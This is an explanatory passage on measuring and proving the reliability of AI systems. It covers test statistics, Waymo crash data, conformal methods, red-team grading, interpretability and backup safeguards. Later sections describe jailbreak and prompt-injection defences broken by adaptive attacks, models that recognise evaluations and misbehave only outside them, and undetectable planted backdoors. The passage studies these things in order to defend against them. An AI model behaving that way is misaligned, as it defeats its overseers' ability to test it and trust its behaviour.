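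Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that takes one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to reach the one-in-a-billion target. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls take ten or more inputs a second. The lactate property, however, is well suited to fast testing. A computer that checked 100,000 pairs of imaginary patients a second would check three billion in about eight hours, and finding no failures would bound the failure rate for that kind of pair at one in a billion.

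The hospital can't speed up its count of missed sepsis cases in this way, because doctors have to establish who really had sepsis. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is relatively modest. Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, and shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they can't do so in every case, he expects safety standards to leave quantification out, and developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

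### 275 million miles without a death

Self-driving cars have made the rule of three a matter of public policy. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the inputs to their best-known figure, which are a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95 per cent confidence. Treating each mile as a trial gives

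n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The cars would have to drive all of these miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate a car's safety before release by test-driving alone.

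The calculation also assumes that the car, the roads and the pattern of driving stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion but states this assumption explicitly. He adds that the long wait applies to someone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since collected a sample of this size by carrying passengers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison it lists, by its own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and compares Waymo's crash reports with police records for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries,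 with serious injuries and with airbag deployments.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. They kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
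|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury, at intersections | 96% | 87 to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Airbag deployment, at intersections | 91% | 76 to 98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any that people would normally report to police | 68% | About 60 to 76% |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85 to 99% |

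The last two intervals are rough calculations from the published counts that assume crashes are independent and the human rate is exact. The final row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The insurers' study is valuable because Waymo didn't conduct it, although it uses mileage figures that Waymo supplied. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. People don't report about half of their crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the true difference may be larger.

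The comparison also favours Waymo because the human drivers include people who are drunk or tired. Its coverage is limited, since the figures on Waymo's website leave out freeways and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, which violates Strigini's assumption that the system stays fixed.

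Waymo's driving record still can't show whether its cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. The cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over that distance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths separately. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, but the company could collect it only after putting the cars on public roads.

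### Conformal prediction and risk control

The hospital can also use a sample to adjust a model. In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the analyst makes the set large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate.

The analyst takes n cases that the model didn't see in training and gives each a score for how badly the model did on the true answer. The score might be 1 minus the probability the model gave to that answer. The cut-off is the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is

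⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 900th lowest score. Suppose the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to take any of 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the cut-off at least 900 times in 1,000. This guarantee holds however the model works, but a poor model produces large, unhelpful prediction sets.

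For a sepsis alarm, a limit on missed cases is more useful than a set of answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of loss. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. If R is the average loss on the calibration cases, the analyst picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

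(n × R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The hospital's loss is 1 for a missed sepsis patient and 0 otherwise. The analysts can allow at most 19 misses in 200 fresh sepsis cases if they want to keep the expected miss rate at 10 per cent or less, since (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10 per cent. The network missed 24 of 200 in the earlier test, so they would probably have to lower its alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

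This limits the average miss rate over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. About one sample in 20 would lead to a true miss rate above 13.6 per cent. If the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that its own miss rate is below 10 per cent, it can allow only 12 misses in the 200.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. The method splits each answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones, using a cut-off chosen from answers whose claims were already labelled right or wrong. It could guarantee that 80 to 90 per cent of answers contained no false claim, while keeping most of the original text. This bounds the failure rate of a very large model, but it permits errors in one in every five to ten answers.

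### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee of local robustness for networks that are too large for a verifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them with the network, and returns the most common class.

Moving the original image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the image can move before the winner could lose its majority:

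R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the winner gets at least 97.7 per cent of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 1, so no change with a straight-line length below 1 can alter the answer.

The program estimates p from a sample of votes, so the result is statistical. But it draws the noise itself for the image in question, so the guarantee does not require future images to resemble past ones. The guarantee covers only the voting system, not the original network. It also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image.

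On ImageNet photographs, their system classified 49 per cent of test images correctly and certified those answers against changes of length 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using a separate network to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, moves each by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Guarantees for larger changes need more noise, which hides detail. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 to 44 per cent as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

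### High-confidence fairness constraints

A developer can also build the statistical test into training. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, ask the user to write a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably. Their training algorithm, a, takes data D and must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

so the chance that it returns an unacceptable model is at most δ. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that the candidate is acceptable, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

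The hospital might require miss rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. In a test on 200 men and 200 women with sepsis, a candidate model misses 23 men and 25 women. The observed gap is 1 point, but the upper bound on the true gap is about 6.3 points, so the algorithm rejects the model. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same miss rates, the bound falls to about 3.4 points and the model passes. The hospital would need a whole year's sepsis cases for that test.

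Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams while limiting the difference in average error between men and women. The guarantee assumes that future students resemble those in the records. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) relaxes this assumption to let some groups become more or less common, and reports that its method produced fair models on student data where existing methods failed.

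### When the bounds stop holding

A bound from last year's patients may not apply to next year's. If no kind of patient becomes more than five times as common, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold, so the hospital's bound of 0.03 per cent would become 0.15 per cent. But no multiple can account for a kind of patient who was absent from the sample. Analysts can look for a shift by training a second model to tell old records from new ones. If it can tell them apart, analysts can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new patients. This widens the bound because the estimate then depends mostly on fewer records.

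These weights don't help if the same measurements come to mean something different, for instance after a new treatment changes who develops sepsis. Gibbs and Candès (2021) therefore proposed adjusting conformal prediction after every case:

new α = α + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the last set did not contain the true outcome and 0 if it did, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Each miss makes the next sets larger. The long-run error rate approaches the target no matter how the cases change, though it may exceed the target for some periods. The method requires the hospital to learn the true outcomes promptly.

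Using the same test set repeatedly also weakens a bound. If analysts test 20 versions of a network on the same 10,000 probes and keep one that never fails, it may have passed by luck. They can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent risk among the 20 versions, which roughly doubles the bound from 3/n to 6/n. The correction works only if they fix the list of versions in advance. If they repair the network after studying its failures, they need new probes. Butler and Finelli likewise argue that a repaired piece of ordinary software is a new program and needs its own test.

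Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this problem by collecting new test images for two popular collections. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. The researchers attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder, even though they had tried to copy the original selection process. They didn't blame years of reuse, because the models that did best on the old images still did best on the new ones.

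The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Ten thousand probes based on 500 patients, 20 for each, contain much less information than probes of 10,000 different patients. The safe correction is to count each patient as one trial. The analysts could then claim only that the model would fail at least one of the 20 probes for fewer than 0.6 per cent of patients. This bound is 20 times weaker than the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 independent trials would give.

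None of these corrections protects against someone who chooses the inputs. A bank may show that its fraud detector fails on fewer than one random transaction in a million. At that failure rate, a criminal with a copy of the detector could try 1,000 random variants a second and find one that works in about 17 minutes. A proof or randomized smoothing could protect the bank, but only against the kinds of change they cover. Against other changes, the bank has to rely on measures such as limiting the number of attempts and red-teaming, which gives no bound.

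A model with a low average failure rate can also work badly for a particular group. If 1 per cent of the hospital's patients are on dialysis, about 100 of the 10,000 probes concern them, and a run with no failures would only bound their failure rate at 3 per cent. The hospital would need 10,000 probes of dialysis patients to lower that bound to 0.03 per cent. If it wanted bounds for 20 groups to hold simultaneously, each bound would again be about 6/n, where n is the number of probes in that group. Conformal prediction can similarly be calibrated separately for each group.

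An average failure rate can be very different from the rate in a particular city. In the insurers' study of Waymo, the overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, but IIHS reports that the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, although the sample was too small to establish whether Waymo's cars were worse.

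## Judging red-teaming, evaluations and explanations

A bank that worries a criminal might get a copy of its fraud detector can hire a red team to play the criminal. Suppose the team tries for two weeks to get fraudulent transactions past the detector and fails. Either the detector has no weakness of the kind the team looked for, or the team missed it. The value of the result depends on how often the team would find such a weakness if one existed.

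Say the bank's managers thought beforehand that the detector was as likely as not to have a serious weakness. If the team would find such a weakness 95 per cent of the time, the chance that one remains after a clean search is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5 per cent

If the team would find a weakness only 5 per cent of the time, the chance that one exists is still 49 per cent after a failed search, so the bank has learned almost nothing. The bank can roughly estimate the team's detection rate by planting 20 weaknesses in copies of the detector and counting how many the team finds. Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers in much the same way, with hidden counterexamples. The count may overstate the team's detection rate, though, because planted weaknesses can be easier to find than natural ones.

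### Defences that fell to later attacks

Weak searches are common in published research. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed, without proof, that small changes to an input would no longer fool their networks, even if the attacker had full access. Most automatic attacks follow the gradient, which measures how each small change to the input affects the output. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless, so the standard attacks failed. The networks still had weaknesses, which attacks designed around the defence could find.

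Researchers later began checking new defences for five warning signs of this effect. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't cover every case, so a defence that passes the check may still have the effect.

The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against two kinds of misuse. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. According to the original reports, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The team broke all 12, most of them with attacks that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's ready-made attacks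 had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the team's own attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The team also ran a competition in which over 500 human testers succeeded in every scenario, while the ready-made attacks succeeded in none.

This record should affect what a reviewer believes before the search begins. If a reviewer starts out 90 per cent sure that a new defence has a serious weakness, and the team that finds 95 per cent of weaknesses searches and finds none, the reviewer should still put the chance of one at 31 per cent. The 12 defences may not be typical, since the researchers picked them to cover a range of techniques. The researchers also warn against comparing success rates across defences, because they tested different defences on different tasks.

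### Grading a search

| | Weaker evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A fixed list of old attacks, or an automatic search that stops early | Weeks of work by experts, together with large automatic searches |
| Access | The testers see only the model's final answers | The testers also see its scores, weights and gradients |
| Independence | The developer's own staff, who would like the search to fail | Outsiders who gain by finding a fault and are free to publish it |
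| Knowledge of the defence | The testers don't know what protects the model | The testers have the full design and time to tailor their attacks to it |

Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it within 24 hours, because attackers can rent the same machines. They also find that simple programs break defences of image classifiers far better than people do, but that expert humans routinely outperform automatic attacks on language models. A developer who reports only automatic attacks on a language model has therefore left out the strongest attackers.

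A reviewer should compare the testers' access with the likely attacker's. If the bank's testers could read the detector's weights and criminals can only submit transactions, a test that finds no failures is stronger evidence than if their access were reversed. The reviewer should still assume that attackers will eventually learn how the defence works, as security engineers traditionally do.

Testers' independence depends largely on their motives. The near-zero attack success rates came from the papers that proposed the defences, and their writers had little reason to keep attacking once the defences passed the standard tests. But testers can have ties to the people whose defences they test. Nasr and colleagues broke one defence for which they cite a member of their own team, Schulhoff.

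Even a search that scores well in all four rows gives only a heuristic guarantee. It can fall short in two further ways that more of the same effort would not fix.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation gives a model prepared tasks and records how it behaves. The hospital's sepsis network gives a record the same score in a test as on the ward, but a general-purpose language model may be able to detect when it is being tested and behave differently. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on explaining neural networks, claims that AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them. The essay cites no measured rate, so this is an expert's judgement rather than a finding.

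An evaluation would be much less reliable even if the model recognised only some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes for real and never in one it recognises as a test. In 1,000 tests that it can't recognise, evaluators would expect ten failures and would almost certainly see at least one. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, they would expect one failure and have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If they see none, only the 100 tests that the model took for real count, so the rule of three bounds its failure rate in real situations at 3 per cent, rather than the 0.3 per cent they would get by counting all 1,000. Evaluators can't make this correction without knowing the recognition rate, and a model that has recognised a test may give no sign of it.

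Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use. But if a model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal how it behaves elsewhere. *Returning to ARC* gives a reason why some models might behave well only in tests. A system whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look good in evaluations, and further training might then make it more capable without correcting its goals. Punishing bad behaviour in tests may likewise produce a model that is only better at avoiding punishment. The essay says it is unclear whether current training would lead to these outcomes.

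### Faults that no efficient test can find

A model's builder can also defeat testing on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest builder could put a hidden fault, called a backdoor, into any model. The fault depends on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a tester who can only run the original and altered models can't find a difference between them in any feasible amount of time. If the code had 128 bits, a computer trying a billion codes a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

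The researchers prove a stronger result for certain training algorithms, where the fault stays hidden even from a tester who can read the model's weights and training data. Both results assume that standard cryptography is secure.

A random sample would correctly show that an altered model almost never fails, yet its builder could make it fail at will. A fast verifier would not solve the problem either. If it could prove the honest models robust, it could also tell them apart from the altered ones, which the stronger result rules out for the algorithms it covers. Inspecting the finished model isn't enough, so a buyer would have to find out who trained it and how.

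The results do not show that faults of this kind arise by accident, and they do not cover every way of planting one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) states in its title that faults planted through the training data do not have the same strength. It also cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing a backdoor without detecting it first.

### Does an explanation help anyone predict?

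Testing a network from outside can miss a lot, so the obvious alternative is to look inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. A convincing account of these calculations might reassure a reviewer about inputs that nobody has tried, but that reassurance is justified only if the account is correct.

One way to judge an explanation of a model is to test whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Other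 tools, or more skilled users, might do better, but a developer who cites such tools as evidence of safety should have to show that they improve predictions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between observing something inside a network and knowing the mechanism behind it. It proposes five principles for reasoning from the observation to the mechanism.

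### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter way to check an explanation is to build a proof from it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes the model's weights and the explanation and calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher bound or need less computation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of how small transformers work to prove minimum levels of accuracy. They trained the transformers to pick out the largest of several numbers. At one extreme, a proof can consist of running the model on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. At the other, a one-line proof shows only that the model is right at least 0 per cent of the time. They wrote proofs between these extremes and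 found that understanding the model made the proofs shorter.

A simplified version of the task shows why. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose an engineer works out that the model gives larger numbers more attention. She can check this for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers. She then only has to calculate an upper limit on how much the rest of the calculation could change the answer.

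That last step is the main obstacle. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 0.5, and ten small unexplained effects can each shift the lead by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all ten pushing the wrong way, a total of 1.0, so it can't guarantee the answer. If the ten effects were independent, and each was as likely to help as to hurt, they would overturn the answer only about 5 per cent of the time. A large network has vastly more of these effects, and the gap between the worst case and the usual case grows with their number.

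Gross and colleagues worked with transformers that had a single attention layer and lacked the other components of a normal language model. They could not shorten one part of the proof by much, and they say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model.

### Certified interpretability

Other researchers have handled much larger models by proving much less about them. Most interpretability findings come from studying a network on one input at a time, so they may not hold for nearby inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on the attention weights that hold for every input within a small distance of a given one.

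They applied this to two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. On 60 test sentences, one head behaved as expected in all 60 and the other in 36. They then tried to prove that each head's attention would stay on the same word under very small changes to the input. They succeeded for every sentence with the first head but for only one with the second. When they doubled the size of the changes, the first head still passed on 95 per cent of sentences, and when they doubled it again, they could prove nothing about either head. The method can fail to prove something true, so the failed proofs don't establish that the second head's attention really moves, but they give anyone who relied on the original finding good reason to look at that head again.

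Zhang and colleagues also certified, for 20 of 50 prompts, that the next word from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, would stay the same. For one layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41 per cent of cases, at about 45 minutes per sample. A search had found no counterexamples in 91 per cent of all the cases for that layer, so the method probably failed to certify many cases that were true.

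To calculate these numbers beyond the first layer, the researchers estimated the error by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no false certificate in 450 trials, but the results for deeper layers are not formal guarantees under the definitions used here. The permitted changes cover only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so none of these GPT-2 results covers a sentence in which even one word has changed. The researchers did certify some attention patterns across five paraphrases of a sentence, but only in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model.

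### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center has given up on proof for large networks and is trying to build something between proof and testing. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to rule out every unlucky interaction between the parts of a network, and that it is very hard to prove a pattern is absent. Nobody has proved, for instance, that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though everyone expects it because the digits show no pattern. The Center wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks, using an estimator that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection and then revises its answer.

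A small invented network can serve as an example. It has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- Unit A adds the first two inputs and subtracts 1.
- Unit B adds the last two inputs and subtracts 1.
- The output adds A and B and subtracts 1.

ReLU turns any negative result into zero at each step, so A is 1 when both its inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The same is true of B. The output is 1 only when A and B are both 1, so if they are independent, its average is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

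Someone then points out that both units use the second input. When that input is 0, A and B are both 0. When it is 1, each unit is 1 half the time, and the two depend on separate inputs. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. This is exact, since only one of the eight possible input combinations gives an output of 1.

The first estimate was too low, but it could as easily have been too high. If B had subtracted the second input from the third, it would still have been 1 a quarter of the time, and the first estimate would again have been 1/16. But A and B could then never both be 1, so the true average would be 0. A verifier's limits may be loose, but the true value always lies within them, whereas a heuristic estimate can be too low or too high if everyone has overlooked a connection.

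This also differs from sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) describes an estimator that starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. The Center's estimator should change its answer only for those 100 inputs until someone gives a reason why the others should behave the same way.

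### Surprise accounting

Since such an estimate always remains open to revision, the Center needs a way to judge whether an explanation has left something out. It adds up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

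| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other, so the halves always give opposite answers | 23 | 0 | 23 |

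In the second row, each of the 256 outputs still carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and removes just over 15 bits of surprise, so the net saving is small, but the pattern leads to the full explanation in the last row. That explanation is also a proof, though it doesn't have to be.

The example's designer knew that nothing important was left to find, because he had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying its opposite. For a trained network, the Center would compare the total with the amount of optimisation that went into training. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Under the same method, a plain list of memorised facts counts as a good enough explanation unless someone finds one with a lower total.

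### Estimating very rare outputs

The Center hopes to use such explanations where failures are too rare to find by sampling, like Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Testers would need about 10^18 samples to see one, but they could estimate the three separate rates with about three million.

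During 2025 the Center reorganised its research around the goal described in *Competing with sampling*. For any network, it wants an algorithm that uses the network's structure to estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same computing time. By the time of publication, it had reached this goal for some random mathematical problems, believed it had done so for networks with random weights, and had made partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk by the Center's Jacob Hilton, covers earlier experiments on transformers with one to four layers. In these experiments, methods that used the model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did.

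*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the paper on random weights, confirmed the Center's belief. Its method works through a network one layer at a time without running it on an input. It tracks each unit's average and the correlations between pairs of units, like the one between A and B. With more computing time, it also tracks relationships among three or four units, but it leaves out nearly everything of higher order. For the same amount of arithmetic, the squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

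The advantage was greatest for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for outputs rarer than about one in 5,700. Their method was still off by less than 30 per cent at about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to nearly one in 57 million. However, they count arithmetic operations, and their program spends most of its running time on minor steps that add little to this count.

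The four-layer networks had 256 units per layer, or about 330,000 weights, but the weights were random and the networks did nothing useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls this part of the "base case" and expects trained networks to be much harder. The results so far support this. *AlgZoo*, a summary of the Center's work by the website 4o4-ai, says that the largest trained model the Center more or less completely understands has 32 parameters. For a model with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest number in a list, merely matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough. The Alignment Research Center's own *AlgZoo* says that understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

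The Center plans to build each explanation while the network trains, partly so that the explanation can account for backdoors. This might help a developer who trains a model honestly, but not a customer who receives only the finished weights. Critics, including one commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, worry that an explanation of why a model scores well in training can leave out a hidden plan, because the plan contributes nothing to the score. Someone at the Center replied that it has much clearer answers to such questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that the commenter may not find them comforting.

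*Returning to ARC* gives a less than 50 per cent chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. It gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. According to the essay, if the approach is going to fail, the Center could well find out within 6 to 12 months.

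## Putting provable safeguards around an unproven model

The hospital can avoid choosing between its tree and its network by keeping the network and adding a simple program whose behaviour the analysts can prove. Suppose that program raises an alarm for every patient with a lactate above 4 and a blood pressure below 90, whatever score the network gives. The combined system then meets the doctors' requirement for every possible patient, without any proof about the network. The program does add some false alarms, from patients who fit the rule but don't have sepsis.

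A similar trick guarantees that the score never falls when lactate rises. Suppose the laboratory reports lactate in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 to 20, which gives 200 possible readings. For each patient, a program runs the network with the actual reading and with every lower one, and reports the highest score. A higher reading only adds scores to the list, so the result can't fall. This works for any network, but it takes up to 200 runs per patient. It also raises some scores, so the analysts would have to measure the accuracy again.

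Engineers have developed four main kinds of safeguard that work around a model without analysing it.

| Safeguard | What engineers can prove | What has to be true | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple backup controller | The system stays within stated limits | The monitor's sensors and its model of the system are right, and a safe fallback exists | Performance while the backup is in charge |
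| A check on each output | Every accepted program or proof meets its specification | The specification is right and the checker is sound | Tasks for which the model finds no proof |
| Limits on what outside data can influence | Outside text can't trigger forbidden actions | The labels and policies are right | Tasks that need those actions |
| Private training | No single record changes the model much | Each person's data appears in few records | Accuracy |

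### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known backup design is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. Engineers also build a baseline controller simple enough that they can prove it will keep the machine safe if it takes over anywhere in a "recoverable region" of states. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller before the machine can leave that region. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle, in that its normal flight controller should stay within the conditions that an older, simpler controller could handle.

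Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres a second. The baseline controller only brakes, slowing the robot by 1 metre a second every second, so the robot needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres ahead, and the robot will never hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. But this rule also keeps the robot from reaching the shelves, so the engineers would want a monitor that lets it come closer when it moves slowly. Proving that monitor safe takes more work.

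The proof also depends on how well the brakes work. If a wet floor halved their effect, the robot would need 4 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle 2 metres away at about 1.4 metres a second. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may not work when a physical fault changes how the machine responds, and they propose a version that handles both physical and software failures. Phan and colleagues apply Simplex to neural-network controllers and add a module that adapts the network. In another variant, engineers don't have to prove the baseline controller safe in advance, because the monitor checks more while the machine runs.

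Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Errors can be dangerous in a real machine, so the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) blocks unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards. In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learning program tries to use as little energy as possible, and the tank must never overflow or run dry.

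The researchers' software treats this as a game against the tank and assumes the tank will always behave in the worst possible way. Opening the valve for three seconds could add 6 litres, so the shield doesn't let the program open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank could lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed, so when the water gets low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way enforces the safety rules and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, under the description of the tank, it could lead to a violation.

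They tested shields on the tank, a robot on a grid, a simulated car and an Atari submarine game. The shielded programs broke none of the safety rules and did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. But the test conditions favored the shields. In the grid experiments, the description of the environment was exact. In the submarine game, the shield got its information directly from the simulator, while the learning program had only the picture on the screen.

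Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the tank sprang a leak and lost 5 litres a second, their description would no longer match it, so the proof would no longer apply.

### How much a backup is worth

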